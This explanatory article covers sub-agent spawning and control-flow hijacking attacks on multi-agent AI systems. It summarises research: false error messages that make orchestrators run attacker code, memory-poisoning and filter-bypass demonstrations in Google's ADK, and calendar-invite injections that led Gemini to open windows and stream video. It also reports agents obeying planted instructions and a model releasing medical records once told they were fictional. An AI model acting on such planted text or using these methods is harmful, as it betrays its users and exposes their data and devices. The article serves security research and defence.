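# Sub-agent spawning attacks on AI agents

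## What a sub-agent spawning attack is

A sub-agent spawning attack is an attack on an AI system in which one agent can hand work to another. The attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as in an email, web page, shared document or code repository. The text leads the agent to pass a task to a second agent, either an existing one or a new one it creates, and the second agent does something for the attacker that the user never asked for. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system or any contact with the user.

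An AI agent here is a large language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. That program, called the harness, builds the text the model reads at each step (the model's context), runs tools such as a web search or a command line, and starts other agents. Delegation means handing a task to another agent. The orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's request, splits it up and decides which other agents act. The agents it calls or creates are its sub-agents.

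### From request to result

Suppose a user wants the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from 2025, uses this example. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory, because a long run can exceed the amount of text the model can hold at once. It then creates sub-agents and gives each one a brief with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The sub-agents search the web in parallel and report back to the lead agent, which creates more sub-agents if it needs them. Once the lead agent has enough information, it passes the findings to another agent, which adds citations before the user gets the list. A single agent, searching one step at a time, failed on the same question.

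The model decides how many sub-agents to create and what instructions to give them as it works, based on whatever it has read so far. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple query, so the company added rules of thumb about effort to the prompt. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the options an agent may have when deciding whether to delegate: do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, give it to another agent it has come to trust, or give it to one it has never worked with. In a spawning attack, an attacker tries to make this choice for the agent.

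An attacker can reach the system because it has to read what strangers wrote. The agent must look for the board members' names on the web, where anyone can publish, and a research agent that refused to open such pages would be useless. Outsiders influence what it reads even without an attack. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents preferred content farms, which are sites built to rank high in search results, to more authoritative sources that ranked lower. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that other kinds of agent also open emails from unknown senders, browse user-generated content and analyse shared files as part of their normal work. Web browsers had a similar problem and adopted strict rules to keep one site's code away from another site's data. Triedman and colleagues find that in multi-agent systems the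 boundary between trusted and untrusted content is blurry, and that it is unclear what, if anything, protects it.

### Planted instructions and confused deputies

The basic technique is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it is following an instruction in text that the recruiter supplied as data.

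David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database engine can treat whatever is entered strictly as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV. Training and careful marking of the data make attacks on language models harder, but he thinks they may never make them impossible. He recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

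The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory it was stored in, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler could write to it, and it overwrote the billing records. Nobody had broken into anything, and the compiler worked as its programmers had built it. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority.

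AI agents fit this pattern closely. The author of a web page cannot run commands on a reader's laptop, but the reader's agent may be able to. When there are several agents, the confusion can also spread from one to another. Triedman and colleagues describe sub-agents that read hostile content and report back to an orchestrator, which acts on the attacker's request because it appears to be the output of a trusted sub-agent. They call this control-flow hijacking, in which planted content changes which agents run and in what order. The attack targets the coordination between agents, so it isn't enough to check whether each agent would resist a planted instruction on its own.

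### Tool, user, system

Developers know that a model's context mixes text from many hands, and they train models to rank it by source. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and the model should put the higher level first when two instructions conflict. The labels differ from one company's interface to the next. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, map four of these interfaces onto a single scale of instruction levels:

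tool < user < system-effective

The tool level holds what tools return, such as a file's contents or a command's output. The user level holds the user's messages and any task that the harness presents as a user's request. The level above both holds system prompts, developers' instructions and the standing instructions of custom sub-agents. It is called "system-effective" because text at this level can constrain an ordinary user task but does not necessarily override the harness's own core prompt.

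The level of a piece of text depends on how it reaches the agent. A README file that an agent opens with its file-reading tool enters at the tool level. Several harnesses automatically load AGENTS.md, a file in which programmers leave standing instructions for coding agents. He et al. found that it enters at the user level in OpenAI's Codex and at the system-effective level in Kimi and OpenCode. The same sentence can therefore enter at any of three levels, depending on which file contains it and which product loads the file.

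This allows an attack that involves no forgery. Let P(c) be the level at which a piece of content *c* first enters the system, and P′(c) the level the harness gives it when building a later context. Instruction privilege escalation has occurred when P′(c) > P(c). Ordinary delegation can cause this. The orchestrator reads a file (tool level) and copies a task from it into a brief, which the harness puts into the sub-agent's context as a user message (user level). If an attacker instead made a file look like a user message, a well-trained model might recognize the forgery. After delegation there is no forgery to recognize, because the harness itself attached the higher label. The sub-agent then gives the text the weight of a user's request, as it was trained to do.

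*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes the same upward movement between message roles, as well as a second kind of movement, in which text moves to a place where it lasts longer or reaches further. For example, an instruction from one session may end up in a memory file that the agent loads again after a restart, or even when it works on a different project. The paper reports that one attack can move text in both ways at once.

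### DeepMind's definition and the poisoned critic

The attack gets its name from *AI Agent Traps*, a paper that Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind posted on the preprint server SSRN in March 2026. The paper sorts content that people could plant online to misdirect visiting agents into six families. "Sub-agent spawning traps" belong to the family that targets an agent's actions. The paper defines them as traps that exploit an agent's ability to create sub-agents, start new threads or delegate tasks to external services. The attacker presents a problem that seems to call for a specialist or for many workers at once, and the parent agent responds by creating a malicious or compromised sub-agent inside its own trusted workflow.

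For example, an agent that manages a software project might find instructions in a repository to create a dedicated "Critic" agent to review the code. The instructions include a system prompt for the critic, written by the attacker. The new critic runs with the parent system's privileges but serves the attacker, perhaps by voting to approve malicious code or just by using up computing resources.

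The request in this example looks like good practice, because programmers do ask a second agent to check the work of the first. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic teaches newcomers to build this kind of sub-agent first, one that reviews code and suggests improvements. A filter for strange or violent instructions would flag little in the request. The damage is also worse than losing one worker, because the attacker now controls a check that the rest of the system relies on.

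The paper reports only "some early evidence" for these attacks and calls for further work on the mechanisms that would let attackers build such traps. The evidence it cites is the study by Triedman and colleagues, for which it gives success rates of 58–90% depending on the orchestrator. Franklin sounded more confident in an X post, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, where he wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. His claim fits the paper's evidence only if spawning is defined broadly, because the orchestrator in the cited experiments sent work to agents that were already part of the system. The experiments therefore support one part of the paper's definition but don't test its own example, in which planted text leads to the creation of a poisoned critic.

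### Calling, creating, installing

The definition covers at least three different things an attacker might do, and they leave different traces and call for different defences.

One form of the attack gets the orchestrator to call an existing agent that the user did not intend. Many systems have a fixed set of agents, such as one that reads files, one that browses, and one that runs code. The planted text gives the orchestrator a reason to call one that the request did not need. The attack adds no new agent and leaves the developers' prompts unchanged, but it influences the sequence of calls and what the orchestrator tells each agent about its task. It works only if the system already has an agent that is useful to the attacker.

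In a different case, the harness starts a new sub-agent, often a general-purpose one, with the attacker's text as its brief. According to Anthropic, an ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code begins with an empty conversation. It does not see the user's earlier messages or the files that the main agent has read, and it works from a summary of the task that the main agent writes. A sub-agent with a bad brief therefore cannot compare it with the user's original request and notice that the two are unrelated.

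The attacker can also aim to install a sub-agent definition they have written. In Claude Code, a definition is a text file with a name, a description, a system prompt and, optionally, a list of permitted tools. The main agent uses the description to decide when to delegate. These files can be stored in a project's folder, and Anthropic encourages teams to keep them under version control with the code, so they are copied with the repository. Once a hostile definition is in place, the attacker doesn't need to plant any more text. When a later, innocent request matches the description, the main agent delegates the work to the hostile sub-agent. A user's or project's definition can also replace a built-in sub-agent by taking its name. If the user has not marked a folder as trusted, Claude Code withholds some features from the definitions in it, including hooks, which are commands that run automatically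 at set moments, but it still runs the sub-agent.

He and colleagues treat creation and installation as separate operations because they end at different instruction levels. Text that becomes a brief rises from the tool level to the user level. Text that becomes a definition rises to the system-effective level, where it shapes every later task the sub-agent receives. Installation is usually harder because something has to put the definition file in the right place. In their experiments, the agent first had to run a script that did this. Installation is also the only one of the three operations that can persist after the session ends without further help.

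DeepMind's critic falls between creation and installation. The parent agent creates it on the spot for a single job, but the attacker has written both its system prompt and its task. Whether this is possible depends on the harness. An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent takes its system prompt from a definition and receives the main agent's brief separately, as a task message. If an agent there copied the repository's text into a brief, the poisoned prompt would reach the critic as part of the task message instead of as its system prompt. To get it into the system prompt, someone would have to save a definition first. A harness that let the parent write both when creating the sub-agent would allow the attack as DeepMind describes it.

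### Three meanings of "elevated rights"

Reports of these attacks often say that the attacker gained elevated rights or escalated privileges. Both terms imply a baseline, which differs from case to case, and leaving it out causes much confusion.

Sometimes the agent that ends up doing the attacker's work has more access than the agent that read the planted text. The first may be able to run code, for example, while the second can only open web pages. Developers divide tools this way on purpose, following the rule of least privilege, which gives each component only the rights its task needs. Anthropic lists the ability to restrict tools among the reasons to use sub-agents. But the division protects little if the agent that reads web pages can cause the one that runs code to be called. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the name "authority drift" for the general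 failure, in which the permission in effect at the tool becomes broader, harder to trace, or longer-lived than what the user originally granted. The paper attributes part of the problem to delegation between agents, which is often implicit. The system infers authority from an instruction or the state of the session instead of issuing a token or a policy decision that someone could inspect.

In other cases the text gains authority as it moves between agents. A sentence that entered at the tool level reaches another model at the user level or above, though the agent that receives it may have no more tools than the agent that first read it. How a harness treats a message can depend on its direction. Anthropic's documentation describes a main agent that receives a sub-agent's report under a header stating that instructions inside it carry no authority from the user, whereas a sub-agent treats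 messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction of its task. No message from any agent, however, counts as the user's approval when a permission prompt is pending.

A new sub-agent can also inherit memory, credentials and tools from its parent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) studies how attackers can exploit this inheritance when an agent spawns sub-agents. The sub-agent may have no more access than its parent, but an attacker who could previously only write text on a web page can now write the task for an agent that holds someone else's credentials. How much a sub-agent inherits is a design decision, and the defaults can be generous. A Claude Code sub-agent gets most of the main conversation's tools unless its definition narrows them. It also inherits the main conversation's permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need the user's consent. If the user has turned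 off permission prompts for the main conversation, the sub-agent runs without them too, even if its own definition specifies a stricter mode. A "fork" is a special kind of sub-agent that starts with a copy of the parent's entire conversation so far.

An attack can produce one of these gains without the others. If a read-only sub-agent is given a task copied from a hostile file, the text gains authority but the range of possible actions shrinks. A defence can also address only one of them. Correct labels would identify the brief as text from a stranger's file, but the sub-agent would still have the credentials it inherited. Tighter tool lists would limit the damage, but the brief would still look like an order from the user.

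In the best-known demonstrations of 2025, attackers mostly trigger agents that already exist. False error messages steer general-purpose orchestrators towards agents that can run code. Emails and calendar invitations activate other agents inside personal assistants. On ServiceNow, a platform for automating office work, a weaker agent recruits a stronger one. Creating and installing agents becomes more prominent in 2026, with work on inheritance in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and on repository files that make coding agents delegate.

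Results from these studies are hard to compare because an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal, depends on which goal the researchers counted. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark of web agents in which simple planted text partly took over the agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers achieved their full goals far less often. WASP does not test spawning, but a spawning attack can also succeed at one step and fail at the next. The sub-agent may refuse the task the orchestrator delegates, or a permission check may stop the action after the sub-agent agrees. He and colleagues allow for this by defining escalation to require only that the text reach a higher level, whether or not any harm follows.

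## False error messages that redirect an orchestrator

In early 2025, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell Tech built multi-agent systems with three open-source toolkits and gave them ordinary jobs, such as reading a file or a web page. The file or page contained a false error message, and in many runs the system responded by running the attacker's code. Franklin and colleagues take their success rates for sub-agent spawning from these experiments.

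### From a text file to running code

An orchestrator might have two sub-agents, one that opens files and reports what they contain and another that writes and runs code. A user might then ask what is in a file that came from someone else.

The orchestrator calls the file reader, since the request seems to need nothing more. The file reader opens the file and finds text that looks like the output of a failed program. According to this text, the contents can't be displayed normally, and reading them requires running the code it supplies. The file reader passes this on. As far as the orchestrator can tell, a sub-agent it trusts has tried a step, hit an error and reported a remedy. Because the remedy involves running code, the orchestrator hands the attacker's code to the code runner, which executes it.

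The attacker, who at first could write a text file, can now run programs with the code runner's rights. If the code runner works directly on the user's computer, the attacker may gain access to the whole machine. Developers often run such an agent in a container, which isolates programs from the rest of the machine, but Triedman and colleagues warn that the attacker's code can still send out any sensitive data inside the container.

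Each agent did roughly what its developers wanted. In normal use, files are sometimes damaged or compressed and web pages sometimes fail to load, so an orchestrator that gave up at the first error would not be very useful. Developers want it to read the error, look for a workaround and try again with a different agent, and the attack relies on the orchestrator doing this well.

A model trained to rank text by source has a reason to ignore the hidden line in the job applicant's CV, because that line conflicts with the recruiter's request. A false error message appears to help with the user's own task, so there is no such conflict. The orchestrator has to judge whether the message is true, and ranking instructions by source doesn't help with that.

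### Data and metadata in one message

Triedman and colleagues explain the weakness by distinguishing data from metadata. The data is what the user wants, in this case the contents of the file. The metadata is information about the work, such as whether a step succeeded, what went wrong, and which agent the task needs next. An orchestrator uses metadata to choose its next call, so anyone who can write the metadata can influence that choice.

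Ordinary software usually keeps data separate from metadata. When a command-line program finishes, it returns its output and, separately, a number that tells the calling program whether it succeeded. Printing a text file that contains the word "error" doesn't change that number. Agents, however, mostly report to each other in prose. A sub-agent's message may contain both the contents of a file and a remark that another file would not open, with only the wording to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by writing file text that looks like the sub-agent's own error report.

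A similar failure occurs in programs written in languages such as C. A program may store a user's input in memory close to the address of the instruction it should run next. Input that is too long can overwrite that address and make the program run code the attacker chose. Security researchers call this control-flow hijacking, and Triedman and colleagues use the same term for what happens to the orchestrator.

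To say exactly when a hijack has occurred, they look at a run's action trace, the sequence of agents that act and the actions they take. For the file request, the expected trace is short:

user → orchestrator → file reader → orchestrator → user

The false error adds a detour:

user → orchestrator → file reader → orchestrator → code runner → orchestrator → user

In a control-flow hijack, planted content leads the system into a sequence of agent calls that serves the attacker. The attack is defined by that sequence, so it can qualify even if no single sentence in it looks malicious. If planted text makes the file reader summarise a contract falsely, the injection succeeds and the user gets a wrong answer, but it isn't a control-flow hijack because the same agents run in the same order. The sequence of calls is therefore a natural place for a defence, and the same group later built ControlValve,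 which restricts the sequences a system may follow.

A trace can also change without an attack. Some files need unpacking before they can be read, and the orchestrator is then right to call the code runner. This ambiguity hardly arises in the experiments, because the success rates count runs in which the system executed malicious code.

A false error can also mislead an agent that works alone. *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on defending agents against hostile tool output, treats this as a separate attack class called "error hijacking". In its example, a file-reading tool returns a fake system notice instead of the file's contents. According to the notice, the system can't currently handle the exact amounts a user enters, so the agent must pay a sum chosen by the attacker to a recipient the attacker has also chosen. The agent can make this payment itself because it already has a payment tool. When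 agents delegate, a false error read by an agent with few permissions can also lead to an action by an agent with many more.

### Three toolkits and four models

In their main experiments, Triedman and colleagues paired two user queries with three false-error templates and ran each pairing ten times. They tested GPT-4o and three other models of the period in systems built with AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit; CrewAI, which groups agents with assigned roles into a "crew"; and MetaGPT, which gives agents the roles of people in a software company.

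Each combination of model, toolkit and carrier had 60 runs, ten for each pairing of the two queries with the three templates. A rate of 58% therefore means 35 successes, and 90% means 54. If the runs were independent, 35 successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 46% and 70%, and 54 with a rate between about 80% and 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs cover only six pairings. Repeating a pairing ten times shows how consistently a system responds to it, but provides little evidence of how the system would respond to an untested request or error message.

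The researchers delivered the false error in several ways, the simplest being a local text file, as in the example above. They also used web pages, which matter more in practice because the attacker doesn't need to get a file onto the user's machine. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, attacks from web pages led the system to execute malicious code in 58–90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the attacker's code every time.

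The attack success rate depended on the model as well as the toolkit. In one set of AutoGen results, the four models' rates ranged from 33% to 88%. On MetaGPT, the web attack succeeded in 48.5% of runs on average across the models. Since GPT-4o reached at least 58% with every orchestrator, the other three models must have averaged about 45% or less there.

Triedman and colleagues also put the false error into an image of a web page and into spoken audio, and the attack could work in both forms. Some web agents look at screenshots of pages, so a filter that searches a page's code for hidden text would miss an error message inside an image. Speech lacks the layout and typography that make a program's error report recognisable on a screen. Since the attack can still work through audio, the orchestrator seems to respond more to the message's content than to its appearance.

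### When one agent refuses and the system goes on

For comparison, Triedman and colleagues tried ordinary indirect prompt injection, in which the planted text gave an instruction without posing as an error. It almost never worked. They conclude from this and from the high success rates of false errors that a system can be open to control-flow hijacking even when its individual agents resist prompt injection.

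The conclusion is sound for the systems they tested, but the near-zero baseline doesn't mean that GPT-4o was good at resisting injection. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, includes a simpler attack for comparison, in which one planted message tells the agent to put the attacker's task ahead of the user's. It succeeded against GPT-4o 62.5% of the time. The division of labour between agents probably explains much of the difference. A file reader that obeys an instruction to run code still can't run it, because it has no tool to do so. The attacker's request has to reach an agent that can run code, and a false error gives the orchestrator a good reason to pass the request on, while a blunt command doesn't.

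If this is right, least privilege helped protect these systems until the orchestrator undid it in response to a message it could not verify.

In some runs, an agent recognised that something was wrong and refused to take part, but the system completed the attack anyway. A refusal applies only to the agent that makes it. The orchestrator receives the refusal as another failed step, and an orchestrator built to recover from failures may try another agent or rephrase the task. A warning can make matters worse if it describes or repeats the content it warns about, because the orchestrator then receives the attacker's proposed remedy. A refusal would stop the attack only if the harness ended the run in response.

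*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026), a study of web agents, describes two properties of multi-agent systems that help explain such runs. Each sub-agent sees only a fragment of the context, which makes it harder to check whether a web address is the one the user mentioned or whether a password belongs on the current site. Agents may also trust a message from another agent more than the same message from outside. Both properties apply to the code runner in the Cornell Tech attack, because it receives only a job from its own orchestrator.

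### Where 58–90% comes from

The 58–90% range has been widely quoted outside the context of these experiments. The abstract of the paper's first version, from March 2025, contains no success rates. Triedman and colleagues presented a later version at COLM 2025, a conference on language models, and its abstract gives the range with both conditions, GPT-4o and web-based attacks.

When Franklin and colleagues cited the range as evidence for sub-agent spawning traps, they mentioned only one of its conditions, that it depends on the orchestrator. The Decoder, summarising their paper, described a repository that tricks an agent into launching a new sub-agent with a poisoned prompt, and reported that "these attacks" succeed between 58 and 90 percent of the time. The experiments behind the range measured how often the system called an existing code runner that then ran the attacker's code, but a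 reader would naturally take the figure as the success rate for creating poisoned sub-agents.

The range also assumes that the user has asked for something that brings the system to the planted content, and that the system includes an agent that can run code. An attacker's chance of success against an arbitrary user is the chance that the user's agents read the content multiplied by the chance of a hijack once they have. The experiments estimate only the hijack rate. The overall chance of success may be close to that rate for an attacker who can email the file to a chosen victim, but it could be far lower for one who puts a page on the open web and waits.

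The first version of the paper also contains averages that don't match the individual results. For AutoGen, the rates of 58%, 88%, 88% and 33% for the four models average 67%, but the printed average is 58%. The averages for local files and web pages were probably swapped, because exchanging them makes both correct. CrewAI's averages are correct. MetaGPT's are not, and exchanging them doesn't help. Its web results average 48.5%, but the printed average is 45%. These errors don't affect the 58–90% range, which comes from the results for one model and is repeated in the conference abstract. Comparisons between toolkits should use averages recomputed from the individual results.

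### The attack in Google's Agent Development Kit

In July 2025 the security company Trail of Bits released pajaMAS, a set of demonstrations of the attack and several variants in a different toolkit, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The accompanying article, *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, explains how each one works. It gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks are possible in ADK but not how reliable they are.

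The basic demonstration copies the kind of system that Triedman and colleagues attacked, with an orchestrator, an agent that browses the web and an agent that runs code. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the orchestrator gives the job to the web agent. Text on the page then leads the web agent to delegate to the code runner. The web agent makes the harmful call itself, unlike in the file reader example, where the orchestrator made it, because ADK offers agents a tool for transferring work to one another. A safeguard that examined only the orchestrator's decisions could miss this handover.

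Trail of Bits wrote several hostile pages for the demonstration, some blatant and some subtle, so a false error message is one of several ways to redirect the orchestrator. The company lists fake error messages, invisible text, QR codes and comments in a page's source code as ways to get instructions past a check.

In other demonstrations, the planted text does its harm later. In one, the web agent has a tool for saving the user's preferences, and a hostile page gets it to save a "preference" about what to do when it next finds code on a website. When the user later asks about a page on birds that happens to contain code, the web agent follows the stored preference and sends the code to the code runner. ADK implements this kind of memory by adding a paragraph to the model's context, so the attacker's sentence appears there as though the user had said it. Someone who investigated only the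 page on birds would miss the cause.

Another variant uses the stored preference to steal data. The web agent first saves the preference, then opens a page of medical records at the user's request, and then visits a page with deliberately unfinished code. The agent completes the code using the medical records and sends it to the code runner, which transmits the data to the attacker. Confining the code runner to a container would do little to prevent this, since the web agent sends it the records. Trail of Bits adds that a model refused to release the records but complied when told they were fictional.

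An attacker can also use one agent to write the text that compromises another, because the code runner can create web pages and the web agent can read them. In the demonstration, a page gets the code runner to start a small web server, and a comment in the code then gets the code runner to send the web agent to a second page on that server. The second page plants the lasting preference. It did not exist when the user made the request, so no scan beforehand could have found it.

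Trail of Bits also tested a defense in which a separate model checks incoming web content for attacks. The attacker gets past it by putting the instruction in the web address, after the "#" sign that normally points to a place on the page. The check treats only the contents of web pages as a possible source of hostile text, so it lets the address through. Trail of Bits recommends attaching a record of origin to each piece of text, extending the record as the text passes between agents, and having ordinary software block forbidden handovers. This would restore some of the separation between data and metadata that is lost when agents communicate in prose.

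*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports a flaw that researchers at the security company Pillar Security found in the public repository where Google develops the Python version of its toolkit, ADK. An attacker could use one AI agent in the repository's automation to attack another and potentially compromise the software supply chain, the code that other developers install and build on. Lisichkin calls it the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production environment. The flaw was in how the project ran its own automated agents, so other systems built with ADK don't necessarily share it.

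### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and the others that Triedman and colleagues tested, so the old rates can't be used as estimates for current systems. In the AgentLAB results, the one-shot message that took over GPT-4o in 62.5% of attempts worked on GPT-5.1 in 2.08%. That drop runs counter to Trail of Bits' 2025 argument that more capable models show higher attack rates. An attack spread over many steps still succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 21.5% of attempts, compared with 79.9% for GPT-4o, so GPT-5.1's resistance to a single planted message only partly extended to longer attacks.

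The improvement has also been uneven across companies. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports indirect injection tests on agents doing legal work, where an attacker might want to redirect a confidential email or slip a damaging admission into a court filing. The attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro running in ADK. They succeeded about 65% of the time against GPT-5.2 in both harnesses that ran it, and against Claude Opus 4.6 they succeeded 9.5% of the time in one harness and 12.5% in another. Success rates differed far more between models than between harnesses running the same model. These attacks target what an agent writes or sends and don't test whether it can be led to call a different agent. The harness may matter more for that kind of attack, as the spread between orchestrators on GPT-4o suggests.

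Low rates can also result from limited capability. In the same tests, 30.9% of the attacks succeeded against OSS-120B, an open model. This was lower than for the GPT models because OSS-120B could handle less context and often missed the planted text.

*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) reports 65 attacks on each of two toolkits from the Cornell Tech study, using models from several providers. Agents in AutoGen refused 34 of them (52.3%) and agents in CrewAI refused 20 (30.8%), a gap the paper attributes to AutoGen's architecture. Its count of successes includes cases where models executed nothing but invented output that made it look as if they had complied. Other models did act, such as Grok 2 in CrewAI, which ran code that tried to contact a cloud provider's internal metadata service and produced real network errors. The remaining 31 attacks on AutoGen and 45 on CrewAI are therefore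 better read as failures to refuse than as completed attacks.

The closest test of control flow on more recent models comes from Malla and Siby. Their survey of attack patterns lists forged error signals between agents as the typical control-flow hijack, but their own attack, the Telephone Loop, works differently. They ran it in CrewAI against a single agent and against a team of agents, with the same user task, model, tools and browser. The attacker controls only the content of web pages.

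In the first stage of the Telephone Loop, a page requests harmless-looking information to get the agents to reveal which roles exist in the team. In the second, the attacker uses those roles to present tasks so that each agent treats the work as another agent's job. The agents hand the task back and forth until the system crashes or exhausts its budget. The attack doesn't affect a single agent working alone, since it has no other agent to hand the task to. Trail of Bits had described a related risk in which attackers extract a system prompt and use it to call particular sub-agents.

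Without added defences, the loop succeeded in 80% of attempts on average against teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and none of the three detected it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack and detected it 92% of the time. Warnings in the agents' prompts raised detection to 33% for one of the vulnerable models. Across the study, such warnings cut the attack success rate against one model from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not make the models safer.

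These are high rates for models more than a year newer than GPT-4o, but the attacker gains much less than in the Cornell Tech experiments, because a loop wastes money and stops the work, while a hijacked code runner can take over a machine. Malla and Siby's results show that web content could still redirect delegation in three of the four models they tried. None of these later studies repeats the Cornell Tech experiments, so they don't show how often a false error message would now get the attacker's code to run.

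## Emails and calendar invitations that call other agents in an assistant

Triedman and colleagues attacked systems they had assembled themselves, but Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked a product that people already used. They sent calendar invitations and emails to their own Google accounts, then asked Google's Gemini assistants ordinary questions about their meetings and mail. Text in an invitation's title led the assistant to open an apartment's windows and, in another run, to stream video of the user to the attacker. The study covers Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-based version of Google Assistant.

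### How a meeting title reaches the orchestrator

Gemini's orchestrator can call agents for particular services. The Calendar agent can list, add and delete events, and the Gmail agent reads mail. The Google Home agent controls lights, heating and other connected devices. On Android phones, a Utilities agent can open other apps.

Google allowed only the orchestrator to start other agents. It also kept whatever an agent read in that agent's own context, so the orchestrator received only the agent's output. A hijacked Calendar agent therefore couldn't call the Home agent directly, unlike the web agent in Trail of Bits' demonstration, which could call another agent itself.

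But the Calendar agent's output has to include the titles of the user's meetings, because the user asked for them. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title. When the user later asks what is coming up this week, the Calendar agent returns the list, and the hostile title enters the orchestrator's context along with the real ones. The attacker has worded it to look as if the list of events has ended and the user has asked for some new behaviour. The title also sets a condition, which is to wait until the user says something like "thanks". The user reads the list and thanks the assistant, and the orchestrator calls the Home agent:

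user → orchestrator → Calendar agent → orchestrator → user → orchestrator → Home agent

This is control-flow hijacking spread over two turns of a conversation. Nassi and colleagues call it delayed invocation. The delay probably makes the attack harder to spot, because the harmful call follows a message the user typed. A check limited to the latest turn would find no outside content.

These titles are much blunter than a false error message. They give the assistant an order and falsely attribute it to the user. Plain orders almost never worked in the Cornell Tech experiments, but the two results can't be compared closely, because the models differ and Nassi and colleagues give no success rates.

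### What the user has to do

The user triggers the attack by asking the assistant about their calendar or inbox, without having to click a link or accept the meeting. Attacks that call another agent also require the user to send one more message. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because, they say, people already do both things several times a day.

The invitation must first get onto the calendar. Users can have Google add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. A stranger's attack depends on the "everyone" setting. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default, but they didn't measure how many do. They also note that some likely attackers, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, are already known senders. An attack in an email's subject line doesn't depend on the calendar setting.

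An attacker can operate a window or boiler this way only if the user has connected it to Google Home, and the attacks that open other apps work only on Android. The model must also follow the planted instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis that divides such attacks into the stages of a malware infection, states that activation depends on a calendar query and is not guaranteed even after one.

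Calendar invites can also carry planted instructions to other assistants, and OpenAI names them as a risk for its browser agent, Atlas. Nassi and colleagues expect two further kinds of attack, which they did not test. In one, attackers hide instructions somewhere other than a message to a chosen victim, such as in the name of a restaurant on Google Maps. The other needs no user action, because it targets assistants that summarise incoming notifications automatically.

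### Fourteen scenarios and eleven demonstrations

The study rates 14 scenarios. Nine use a second agent, and the researchers demonstrated eight of these. The last column of the table gives their estimate of the risk once a set of defences is in place.

| Outcome | Agent or app that acts | Basis | Risk | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive reply | Assistant's own answer | Demonstrated | High | Low |
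| Spam link | Assistant's own answer | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing link | Assistant's own answer | Inferred from spam test | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation through saved memory | Assistant's own answer | Earlier work by another researcher | Low | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Calendar agent | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Opening windows | Home agent | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
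| Turning on the boiler | Home agent | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Home agent | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | Utilities agent, browser | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | Utilities agent, browser | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Streaming video of the user | Utilities agent, Zoom | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meetings | Utilities agent, browser | Demonstrated | Very high | Medium |
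| Leaking emails | Utilities agent, browser | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
| Email worm | Utilities agent, browser | Inferred from email leak | Critical | Medium |

The abstract mentions demonstrations of all 14, but the paper describes only 11. On the project website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair list nine outcomes and leave out phishing, disinformation and the worm. There is less evidence for shared documents, which the paper names as a third carrier, than for invitations and emails. The paper's summary table lists a Google Doc as the source of the abusive reply and the spam link, but the text describes both as starting from an invitation.

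Text in a calendar invitation can also make Gemini trigger actions in other apps. If Gemini opens a link to the attacker's Zoom meeting, Zoom starts and streams the user's video there, because the user has given Zoom permission to use the camera. The Calendar agent itself has no camera access. The attacker can also get Gemini to open a web page, which reveals the user's rough location through the phone's IP address.

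The attacker needed two invitations to leak the titles of the user's meetings. The first got Gemini to include a web address containing the titles in its answer. The second got it to open that address when the user said thanks, and a server the attacker controlled logged six titles. An assistant allowed to open any link can therefore send data out, even if it has no permission to send messages. The email version leaked only the subject line of one email, which is less than its label suggests.

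In all of these cases, an attacker who can write one line that the assistant will read can make an agent or app with more access take an action of the attacker's choosing. The attacker uses Gemini as a confused deputy, without obtaining a password or spawning a new agent.

### How the researchers rated the risk

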